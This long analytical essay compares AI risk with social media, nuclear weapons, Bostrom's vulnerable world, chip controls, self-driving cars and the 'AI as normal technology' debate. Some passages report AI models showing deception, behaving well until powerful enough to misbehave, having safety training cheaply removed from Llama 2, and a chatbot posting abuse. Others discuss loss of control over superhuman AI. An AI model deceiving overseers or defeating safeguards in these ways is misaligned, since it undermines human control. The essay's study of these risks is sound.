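In 2011, 36 per cent of American high-school girls said they had felt persistently sad or hopeless during the past year. The figure rose to 57 per cent in 2021 and fell to 53 per cent in 2023. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause, because the increase began soon after most teenagers got them and was worst among girls, who use social media more than boys do.

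Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied that most studies find weak or mixed associations and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to go online more. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their wellbeing. Haidt and his allies answered that this figure combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys.

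Some of the best evidence on social media and mental health comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one college after another. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Their comparison captures the effect on a whole community, which experiments that pay individuals to leave Facebook miss. But the students were older than the teenagers at the centre of the current debate, and the Facebook of 2005 had no endless feed of videos. Social media probably does some harm to some young people, but nobody has shown that it explains most of the increase in their distress. The harm from leaded petrol was similarly hard to isolate once nearly everyone had been exposed to it.

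### Laws and verdicts

Governments and courts have acted before researchers agreed. Since December 2025 Australia has required large platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts, and companies removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. In the United States, people who say that social media harmed them have avoided Section 230 by suing over design features such as endless feeds, instead of what other users posted.

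In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta over harm to children. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

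In August Meta agreed to pay most American states up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. That is three or four months of its profit, according to CNA's *Meta reaches $18 billion of settlements over children's social media addiction*. The payment includes $5.3 billion that depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms, according to de Andres and Alacaci's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (2026). Unless a parent agrees otherwise, Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. It will also stop showing them how many "likes" a young person's posts receive, and give an independent auditor wide access to information, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The deal needed a judge's approval.

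Other cases have had mixed results. The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in November, when Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. A week later a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts, Curley (2026) reported in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Thousands of lawsuits remain.

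The Los Angeles verdict does not settle the scientific question. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence contributed to one woman's suffering, and it could be right about her even if the average effect on users is tiny. The settlement comes almost 16 years after Instagram's launch. It may improve the evidence, because researchers could compare teenagers just under 18 with those just over 18 if the auditor or Meta shares the data.

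### Who paid for the repairs

The internet is good evidence that a society can connect nearly everything to an insecure network, suffer repeated attacks and recover. Most attacks destroyed data or stopped machines, and people with backups could start again. Engineers learned a lot from each failure and now routinely fix common kinds of fault.

But for most of this history, the companies that wrote faulty software paid little of the cost. Standard licences disclaim responsibility for losses, so customers paid for the patching, the lost work and the stolen money. After the CrowdStrike failure, Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about 500 million dollars and sued. CrowdStrike replied that their contract limited its liability. A manufacturer that does not pay for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them, which may help explain why the changes at Microsoft came more than a decade after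 the Morris worm.

The European Union is now shifting some of the cost of software flaws back to manufacturers. Since September 2026 its Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report flaws that attackers are using, and from December 2027 they must also design their products securely and supply security updates. A separate EU law, which member states must apply from December 2026, makes software companies liable when a defective product injures people or destroys their property or personal data. That law does not cover money that someone sends to a fraudster, or a teenager's unhappiness that nobody can trace to a defect.

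## How the comparisons entered the AI debate, 1945 to 2025

AI researchers who worry about their own field have often taken the atomic scientists as a model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to tell a story from September 1933, when *The Times* reported that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell tells the story as a warning to experts who are sure that human-level AI is far away.

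In 1939 Szilard asked other physicists not to publish their work on chain reactions, to keep the dangerous knowledge from spreading, but a group in Paris published anyway. AI researchers disagree about how much he achieved. According to Hatz, Katja Grace found in 2015 that his success was limited or ambiguous, while Toby Ord stressed in 2022 that Soviet spies had got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until the last moment, because their ideas would leak, rivals would be close behind and little time would remain.

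### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares human invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, such as nuclear weapons. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than good policy.

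Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. He imagines Szilard discovering that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could keep quiet, but somebody else would soon find out, and telling colleagues why they should not publish would spread the secret. The American government might ban nuclear physics, but physicists would wonder why, and scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that in 1933.

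Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, nor can they reliably solve the gravest problems between them. Human motives also vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

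That damage could be the combined result of many attacks by different people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people today. If 8,000 people each killed 150,000 others, close to the higher estimates of the death toll at Hiroshima, 1.2 billion people would die, or 15 per cent of humanity.

Easy destruction is one of four kinds of vulnerability that he describes.

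| Bostrom's name | How the damage happens | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Many people could cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to | Easy nuclear weapons |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | Nuclear forces that an enemy could safely destroy by striking first |
| Type-2b | Very many people each do slight damage because it benefits them | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
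| Type-0 | Everyone means well, but the technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The history of nuclear weapons makes the hidden danger more plausible. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test proved them right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that their Castle Bravo test would yield six megatons, or eight at most. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the yield. It was fortunate that this mistake was not in the calculation about the atmosphere.

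Bostrom mentions AI mainly under the second type. In a race to build superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival.

### What Bostrom would do about it

Stopping technological progress altogether would be unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks it would be a catastrophe in itself. He prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. For instance, scientists could stop looking for cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers and work on detecting epidemics instead.

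Changing people's motives would do surprisingly little to reduce the risk from technologies that make mass destruction easy. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause such destruction even at great cost to themselves, might reduce that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. If the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, with each of the six factors of ten equally likely, halving the number of attackers lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a factor of ten. That would prevent a catastrophe in about 0.3/6 of cases, or 5 per cent. If the range covers only three factors of ten, the figure is 10 per cent.

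Restricting materials can stop a bomb that needs plutonium but not one that needs only something as common as glass, so for general protection Bostrom turns to much stronger policing and global governance. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. At 140 dollars a person, monitoring everyone would cost about 1.1 trillion dollars a year, roughly 1 per cent of world output. He suggests countering dangers from states with a world authority that could make every country give up its nuclear weapons and accept the necessary inspections.

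Governments might have to build these powers before they see a particular danger. A biologist could publish a discovery one week, and a blogger could explain how to kill millions with it the next. Bostrom suggests keeping a surveillance system on standby, though he admits this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism" if the wrong people took it over. He also lists more modest steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories do not need their own machines.

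### Objections to the urn

Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance is conditional, as a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* pointed out, though critics often read him as demanding it. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he writes that it supports surveillance only in proportion to its probability. He is therefore more cautious than his reputation suggests. But he also deliberately leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance and world government, and a government would have to weigh those before basing a policy on his argument.

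The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that luck is very hard to prove and that inventors do not draw technologies at random. A good mechanic can find a fault without checking every part of a car, because he knows how the parts fit together. Ćirković thinks researchers could similarly map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones early. He also argues that totalitarian rule produces some of the people who want to destroy everything, so a surveillance state might increase their number. This is plausible, but his main illustration is a character in a science-fiction novel who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father.

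Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that a technology that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable is extremely unlikely, even without stronger policing or global governance. Nielsen believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium. Burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry could set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would have no warning of this from their long history, because they would hardly ever have seen a fire.

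Nielsen also observes that some dangers depend on circumstances as well as on the laws of nature. Whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how many people are immune to it. The urn metaphor is misleading here because the balls have fixed colours, whereas a new vaccine can make an existing virus much less dangerous.

The thought experiment shows that nothing guarantees a margin of safety. Physics makes bomb material hard to produce, and nobody arranged that for human benefit. But this is no reason to think that AI in particular is a black ball.

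### Extinction, pandemics and nuclear war

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside nuclear war and pandemics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but Meta did not, according to the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction*.

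The statement was one sentence long. The organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice such worries and to "open up discussion", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The signatories compared AI with nuclear war only as a priority, and did not estimate the risk, explain how extinction would happen or propose a remedy. The press release's headline made a stronger comparison, putting the risk "on scale with nuclear war".

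The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. But that suspicion does not fit Hinton very well, because he had left Google a few weeks earlier and was criticising the whole industry.

Eight days before the statement, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had also looked to a nuclear precedent for a remedy, proposing a version of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, for superintelligence. The new agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict what the developer could release. In June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he was favourable to the idea.

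Hatz found that researchers often discuss the IAEA as a model, but that most stress its limits. The agency has had trouble with enforcement. Software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster than international bodies can respond, and private companies do most AI development. Governments have no shared experience like Hiroshima to make them agree about the danger. Several researchers would therefore combine features of the IAEA with those of other bodies, such as those that set aviation standards or assess climate science.

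### LeCun's turbojet

In June 2023, according to TechSpot, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes another version, in which the year is 1920. The earlier date suits his argument better, because Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930.

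LeCun told Time that airliners became extremely safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. The magazine's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

He is right that nobody could have worked out most of the details in advance. But aircraft fail one or two at a time and usually leave wreckage to study. The deadliest accident in aviation history, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and airlines everywhere could then change how crews and controllers spoke to each other. Engineers also do a great deal before anyone flies. A manufacturer has to show that an engine's casing will contain a broken fan blade, usually by breaking one off at full speed.

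The turbojet is a good precedent if early failures of advanced AI are as limited as those of jet engines. LeCun expects them to be, partly because he considers today's language models too weak to be a threat. His opponents think a sufficiently capable system could cause a failure nobody recovers from. The history of jet engines cannot settle this disagreement, because no jet engine could have caused such a failure.

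### Forty-three lessons from nuclear history

By 2025 there were enough studies of nuclear history and AI for Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, to review 43 of them. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. She kept those that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations.

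Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas. The first is the early history of a powerful technology, including Szilard's secrecy and the failed Baruch Plan. The second is strategy between rival states, which includes the 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues to adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power gives up trying to dominate through AI because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. The third is international institutions and agreements. The fourth is safety regulation within countries, where the works are the newest and most optimistic. Several recommend that AI developers, like the owners of nuclear plants, should have to show that a risk is below a set limit before they proceed.

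Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race in 2022 and found that investment in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that complicated safety devices are hard to share without a lot of trust, since each side risks revealing sensitive information. Two countries trying to share methods of controlling AI would face the same problem.

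Hatz's main conclusion is that nuclear history can be useful even though AI is very different. That history provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It also provides warnings, for example that a rival is unlikely to accept a plan that preserves one country's lead. Bold proposals become easier to discuss because governments once seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under international ownership.

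This is a good reason to study the precedent, but a weaker reason to rely on it. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without making recommendations, so her sample probably favours people who found it useful. A precedent used as a warning must also have some similarity to the present case. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid a similar plan for AI only if today's governments would react roughly as Stalin did.

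### The case that these comparisons mislead

The best evidence against arguing by analogy comes from outside the AI debate. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich described an imaginary foreign crisis to students and asked what the United States should do. Some read a version with details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, which recalled Vietnam. The details were irrelevant to the decision, but the first group was more willing to intervene. The students did not rate the crisis as more similar to the war their version recalled, so they apparently did not notice the details' influence.

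Politicians seem to do the same thing. In his 1992 book *Analogies at War*, Yuen Foong Khong found that the American officials who decided to fight in Vietnam reasoned from Munich and Korea, and tended to keep doing so after a colleague had pointed out important differences.

Comparing AI with the bomb suggests two governments in a race, a secret project and eventually a treaty, before anyone has asked whether AI development works like that. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison had described: governments built the bomb, whereas private companies lead in AI; nuclear weapons need large physical plants, whereas AI is digital; and AI may change considerably during a single negotiation, whereas nuclear weapons developed over decades.

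*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses three precedents at once, comparing AI with nuclear technology for its worst risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with earlier computing for the way it spreads. This is better than relying on one precedent, but people still need a way to choose when two precedents conflict. For instance, nuclear history suggests keeping a powerful model secret, while the history of computing suggests publishing it.

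### Uranium and AI chips

Testing a comparison means restating it as a claim about a mechanism and checking whether each part of that mechanism exists in the new case. "AI is like nuclear weapons" is too vague to check. A more useful claim is that governments can limit who has dangerous AI by controlling advanced chips, as they limited who has the bomb by controlling enriched uranium. This works only if dangerous AI can't be built without those chips and governments can control their supply.

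| What an effective chokepoint requires | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Builders cannot do without it | True, unless they have plutonium | True for training the largest models |
| Few suppliers can make it | True | True: one Taiwanese company makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch company |
| Inspectors can find it | Often, because it leaves radioactive traces | Harder, though large data centres use a lot of electricity |
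| The amount needed stays about the same | Mostly true | False: better methods reduce it |
| Each finished product needs more of it | True | False for copying a model, true for running many copies |

The comparison works well in the first two rows of the table. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who made the most detailed case for controlling chips, also recognised problems in the later rows. Chips are not radioactive, and nothing in nuclear technology resembles the release of a trained model.

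The fourth row also matters. Inspectors can keep using 8 kilograms of plutonium as their threshold because the physics of a bomb does not change. In 2024 Anson Ho and his colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years. If a regulator set a fixed limit on computing power, more and more developers would reach the same capability below it.

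The most serious difference is that a trained model can be copied. A country that steals the design of a bomb still needs uranium, but someone who obtains a trained model already has the finished product. As Makrehchi notes, models spread cheaply once developers release their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever obtains a model still needs chips to run it, and very many chips to run millions of copies. Controlling chips can therefore delay the training of powerful new models and limit how widely people use them, but it cannot take back a model that has been released or stolen.

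### Open tools and open-weight models

In April 1995 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that searched computer networks for known security holes. Many people feared it would cause a wave of break-ins, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics. No such wave followed, and defenders now use free tools like it every day. Cases like this appear to support publishing the weights of AI models too.

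A public tool reveals the same weaknesses to defenders as to attackers, so defenders can repair them before attackers do much harm. This works only if outsiders can study the tool, a repair is possible, and people install it in time.

Outsiders can study an open-weight model much more freely than a closed one, although they cannot read its billions of numbers as they would read a program. Fixing an open-weight model is harder because its developer can publish a safer version but cannot withdraw the old one, and users can undo the safety training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and his colleagues undid most of that training in the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

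Whether SATAN is a good precedent for a model depends mostly on whether people can repair the weakness that the model helps someone attack. It is a reasonable precedent for a model whose worst use is breaking into computers, because defenders can also use the model to find flaws in software, although the slow repairs of 2026 show that attackers may still exploit those flaws before they are fixed. It is a poor precedent for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because nobody could send a patch to every human body. The first Covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was exceptionally fast.

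### Convenient precedents

The choice of precedent can largely determine the conclusion. Fujimoto and Benz say openly that they concentrated on nuclear arms control, partly because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers reaching verifiable agreements. They thought that adding other precedents would fragment their argument. But a reader who wants to know how often rivals reach such agreements also needs the cases where they failed to.

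People who think the fears about AI are exaggerated often cite technologies that once alarmed experts and now seem safe. These examples are a biased sample, because the technologies in daily use are mostly those that people managed to make safe. Leaded petrol and CFC sprays come to mind less easily because people stopped using them. A technology that killed everyone could not be among the examples either, because no one would be left to cite it. The same objection applies to Makrehchi's argument that disruptive changes in the past eventually became governable. Those who warn about AI can be just as selective when they remember Hiroshima but forget that C. P. Snow was wrongly certain that nuclear bombs would go off by accident or folly within ten years.

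A fairer method would be to define a group of cases before looking at how they turned out. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner did something like this for a European Environment Agency report in 2013. They examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms, and accepted only four, including the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976. Many of the others involved real hazards or were still undecided. The number was small partly because they counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it.

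### When a prevented disaster looks like a false alarm

Fujimoto and Benz quote two historians of nuclear strategy, Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who wrote that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens". The same is true of precaution in general, which makes it difficult to learn from. Suppose a warning has an even chance of being right. If it is right, disaster is certain unless people take precautions, and the precautions work nine times in ten. If people do nothing and no disaster follows, they know the warning was wrong. If they take precautions and no disaster follows, the chance that the warning was right is still

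(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

It has fallen only from 50 to 47 per cent, so people on both sides can reasonably go on believing what they believed before.

Before the year 2000, many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that these programs would fail when 99 became 00. Governments and companies spent at least 300 billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Programmers had found many faults during testing, so the danger was real. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. The repairs probably prevented trouble in some important systems, but much of the money was probably wasted.

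Researchers could make this comparison because each country had its own computers and prepared to a different degree. They can't make such a comparison for a danger that would reach every country at once, so they have to test the separate steps that would lead to the disaster, as chemists tested how CFCs break down before anyone had measured a hole in the ozone layer.

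## The dispute over AI as a normal technology, 2025 to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on AI as "normal technology" with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Two weeks earlier a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The timing was a coincidence, but readers quickly began treating the two works as opposite ends of the debate.

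Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people can adapt to AI gradually and control it without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough, not that AI is harmless or dull. Their view combines a description of today's AI, a prediction and a recommendation, so evidence against one part is not necessarily evidence against the others.

### How the safety argument works

The argument starts from the gap between inventing a technology and using it. A new method, such as the large language model, matters only after companies turn it into products, people decide to use them and organisations change how they work. After Edison opened his first central power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they rearranged their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following the same course.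 In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most damage. When they reviewed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime, they found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Slow adoption gives regulators time to notice faults and respond.

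Organisations also want proof that a system is reliable before they give it power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. A harder case is a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider this an engineering problem because testers can examine a model's inner workings and use other AI systems to detect deception.

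"AI as Normal Technology" argues against having a person approve every action an AI system takes, since that person would soon approve everything without looking. It recommends methods from ordinary engineering instead, such as automatic shut-offs, constant monitoring and giving each program access only to what it needs for its task.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that most defences against misuse have to lie outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, because only the user knows its purpose. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people whether or not a criminal used AI. For biological weapons, the paper favours concentrating on sellers of the materials and equipment.

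"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience over nonproliferation. For AI, nonproliferation means measures such as licences to build powerful models, export controls and bans on open-weight models. The paper argues that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and training them keeps getting cheaper, and that the theft of a single model could still defeat it.

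Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their own proposals, including more open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a published model, so open models leave less room to change course than this advice suggests.

### Accidents, armies and social media

When Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI accidents with nuclear power, they assume that careless countries mostly harm themselves. This is broadly true of nuclear power, despite the fallout from Chernobyl, but AI accidents might spread further because the same model can run in many countries at once. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a scenario in which an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device destroys data everywhere, but they treat it mainly as an argument against letting one company become so dominant.

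The comparison covers accidents with otherwise harmless applications. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. This is a large omission, since armies have the strongest reasons to adopt a system before it is reliable, and other people often suffer when it fails.

They also concede that social media went badly. Companies paid too little attention to safety, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, where harms are hard to trace. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that most observers were surprised by AI companions and by the delusions some people developed while talking to chatbots. They take this surprise as a reason to build resilience,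 since nobody can prevent a harm they did not foresee. It is also a reason to doubt that society will notice such harms early.

### Self-driving cars

"AI as Normal Technology" takes its best evidence that safety is good for business from self-driving cars. It argues that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, expanded cautiously and came to lead the industry, while less careful rivals failed.

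In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that its software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that the car's safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber stopped developing self-driving cars in 2020 and now offers rides in Waymo's cars through its app. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise did not fully disclose the dragging to regulators. California suspended its permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024.

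Waymo's later record supports the argument. By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reported roughly 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's own employees did most of this analysis, but the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with the company, found a similar reduction in injury claims over an earlier 25 million miles.

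It is too early to say the same about deaths. At the American average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is safer than this average, its makers would need m miles without a death, where

e^(−rm) = 0.05

and r is the average death rate per mile. This gives about 272 million miles, more than twice as far as Waymo had driven.

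Waymo's cars have also recently failed in a way that human drivers do not. In 2025 its cars in Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo changed the software, but the school district recorded more violations afterwards. In December, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at about the same time. Because the cars run the same software, they can block junctions all over a city.

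Tesla fits the argument less well. Narayanan and Kapoor say that critics often accuse it of testing its software on its customers, and in August 2025 a Miami jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a 2019 death involving its driver-assistance system. Yet it is still the world's most valuable carmaker. Four companies are also too few to show that safety causes success, particularly as Waymo had Google's funding.

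The example still shows what made caution worthwhile. Regulators could revoke a permit, and crashes happened in public, usually involving a few people and an easily identified vehicle. A company can give an AI agent access to its files and email without any such permit, and the agent's mistakes may go unnoticed.

### The boldest users

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He thinks they looked at the most careful organisations, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. In July 2025, after an update, the chatbot on the social network X called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company behind it briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

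Alexander also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The doctors had started using it on their own, without a decision by their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that such figures often include harmless uses, such as transcribing notes. In one survey, only about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. These surveys asked different questions, so both figures could be right. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot's advice harmed a patient.

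*AI 2027* depends mainly on AI use by the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces, so the average doctor hardly matters to Alexander's argument. AI companies face few rules about using their own models and know how to use them, so most of the usual obstacles to adoption do not apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scenario but set aside military users, who are central to it. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to 800 million dollars with four AI companies.

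The deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limits on this progress lie outside the technology. They argue that a company had to put self-driving cars on real roads for years to find out how they failed, and that society will not let AI developers run unlimited experiments on people. Alexander replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the years of road testing reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns from experience, and later systems may learn faster.

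In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic said, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This is a long way from a system that improves itself unaided, but it is a move in that direction.

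Alexander accepts that monitoring and shut-offs will help while AI is about as capable as people. He compares relying on them against much more capable AI to relying on a good password against a national intelligence service. Spy agencies need to know that their staff are loyal and their computers are secure, and he thinks AI developers will similarly need systems that would not try to defeat the safeguards.

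### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take this worry furthest. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). The review *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* identifies two familiar obstacles: researchers cannot safely test such a system beforehand, and they cannot correct it afterwards.

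Yudkowsky had earlier called this the "first critical try", meaning an attempt whose failure prevents any further attempts. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and could keep trying. He points out that researchers spent decades building neural networks with a complicated mathematical function when a very simple one worked much better. He fears that the first critical attempt will rely on similarly clumsy methods because nobody will have had time to find the simple ones.

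His more recent *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* includes the case of the Mars Observer, a spacecraft that cost NASA 813 million dollars. NASA lost contact with it after eleven months of flight, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that small amounts of fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had sent probes to Mars before and understood the physics. Its engineers could test parts on Earth, but they could not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

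France learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line. Its generals expected an attack through the forests of the Ardennes to take at least three days and probably a week, giving them time to bring up troops. The Germans got through faster, and France had no chance to apply what it learned from that mistake.

One reader of *Irretrievability* noted that the invasion was also Germany's only attempt, and it succeeded. Having only one attempt makes the consequences of failure serious without making failure likely. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, another commenter agreed that conditions in which mistakes kill everyone differ from those in which they don't, but thought the two might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

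Learning from weaker systems can be extremely valuable and still leave a large risk. Suppose an advanced AI system would have ten serious flaws, any of which would be fatal, and researchers have a 90 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one in weaker systems. The chance that they catch all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If their chance of catching each flaw is 99 per cent, the chance of catching all ten is about 90 per cent. If defences outside the model, of the sort Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, stop half of the flaws that researchers miss in the first case, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 35 to about 60 per cent.

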